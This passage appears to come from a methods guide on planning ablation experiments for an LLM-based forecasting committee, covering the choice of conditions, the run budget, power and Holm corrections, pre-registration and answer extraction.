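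Two systems can be proven equivalent in accuracy and still decide individual cases differently. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model whose scores differed by 0.58 points. One version was wrong and the other right on 9.1% of questions, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. An auditor who counts the decisions that an ablation changes should compare that count with the number that change between two runs of the full system.

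### A plan for four components

Suppose a developer has a forecasting committee with four components: text, figures, stances and debate. The developer has a budget of 6,000 runs and 1,450 past questions with known answers that the model has not seen in training. The developer wants to know which components can be removed without losing 5 points of accuracy, and suspects that text and figures are redundant and that stances matter only in a debate.

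Testing all 16 combinations would spread the budget thinly. A half fraction would not test leave-one-out effects or isolate the two suspected interactions. Seven conditions answer the developer's questions:

| Condition | New runs needed? |
|---|---|
| Full system | Yes |
| No text | Yes |
| No figures | Yes |
| Neither text nor figures | Yes |
| No stances | Yes |
| No debate | No, use the full system's opening votes |
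| Neither stances nor debate | No, use the opening votes of the version without stances |

The first four conditions form a two-by-two design for text and figures. The full system and the last three conditions form a second two-by-two design for stances and debate, which includes the condition that the Federal Reserve study lacked.

| Stage | Cases | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 60 | 360 |
| Main experiment | 890 | 4,450 |
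| Confirmation | 500 | 1,000 |
| Check for changes in the service | 50, reused from the pilot | 100 |
| Total | 1,450 | 5,910 |

In the pilot, the developer runs the full system twice and each of the other four versions that need new runs once, to estimate how often the versions disagree, not to choose the best one. If they disagree on 20% of cases, the main experiment needs 890 cases for 80% power to detect a single 5-point leave-one-out effect at Holm's strictest limit for four tests. If the pilot finds disagreement on 30%, the experiment needs about 1,340 cases, and the developer must accept a larger detectable effect or drop a condition.

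Every case goes through all seven conditions. The developer runs the five new versions of a case close together in time and in random order, so that a change in the service affects them about equally. The developer uses each of three wordings of the shared instructions for a third of the cases and keeps the same wording for a case in every condition. This averages the results over wordings without adding runs. Running the full system on the same 50 pilot cases on the first and last day would reveal a large change in the model.

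Before the main experiment, the developer should write down:

- the metric, the 5-point margin and the reason for it
- what replaces each missing component
- the four leave-one-out tests and the two interaction tests, with a separate Holm correction for each group
- the number of cases, so that nobody stops early when the results look good
- how to score failed runs and how to extract answers.

Answer extraction can matter more than the component being tested, as in Choi and colleagues' debates. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's output, the model's measured accuracy on school maths rose from 23% to 57%.

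The plan is weakest at measuring the two interactions, because 890 cases can reliably detect only interactions of about 6.5 points or more. Finding that two components each look dispensable alone is therefore not enough reason to remove both. In the confirmation stage, the simplified and full systems both answer 500 new cases. If they are equally accurate and differ on a fifth of cases, this test has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points or more. Ho and colleagues ran their extra combination for a similar purpose, to test the prediction from the main effects that it would be best.
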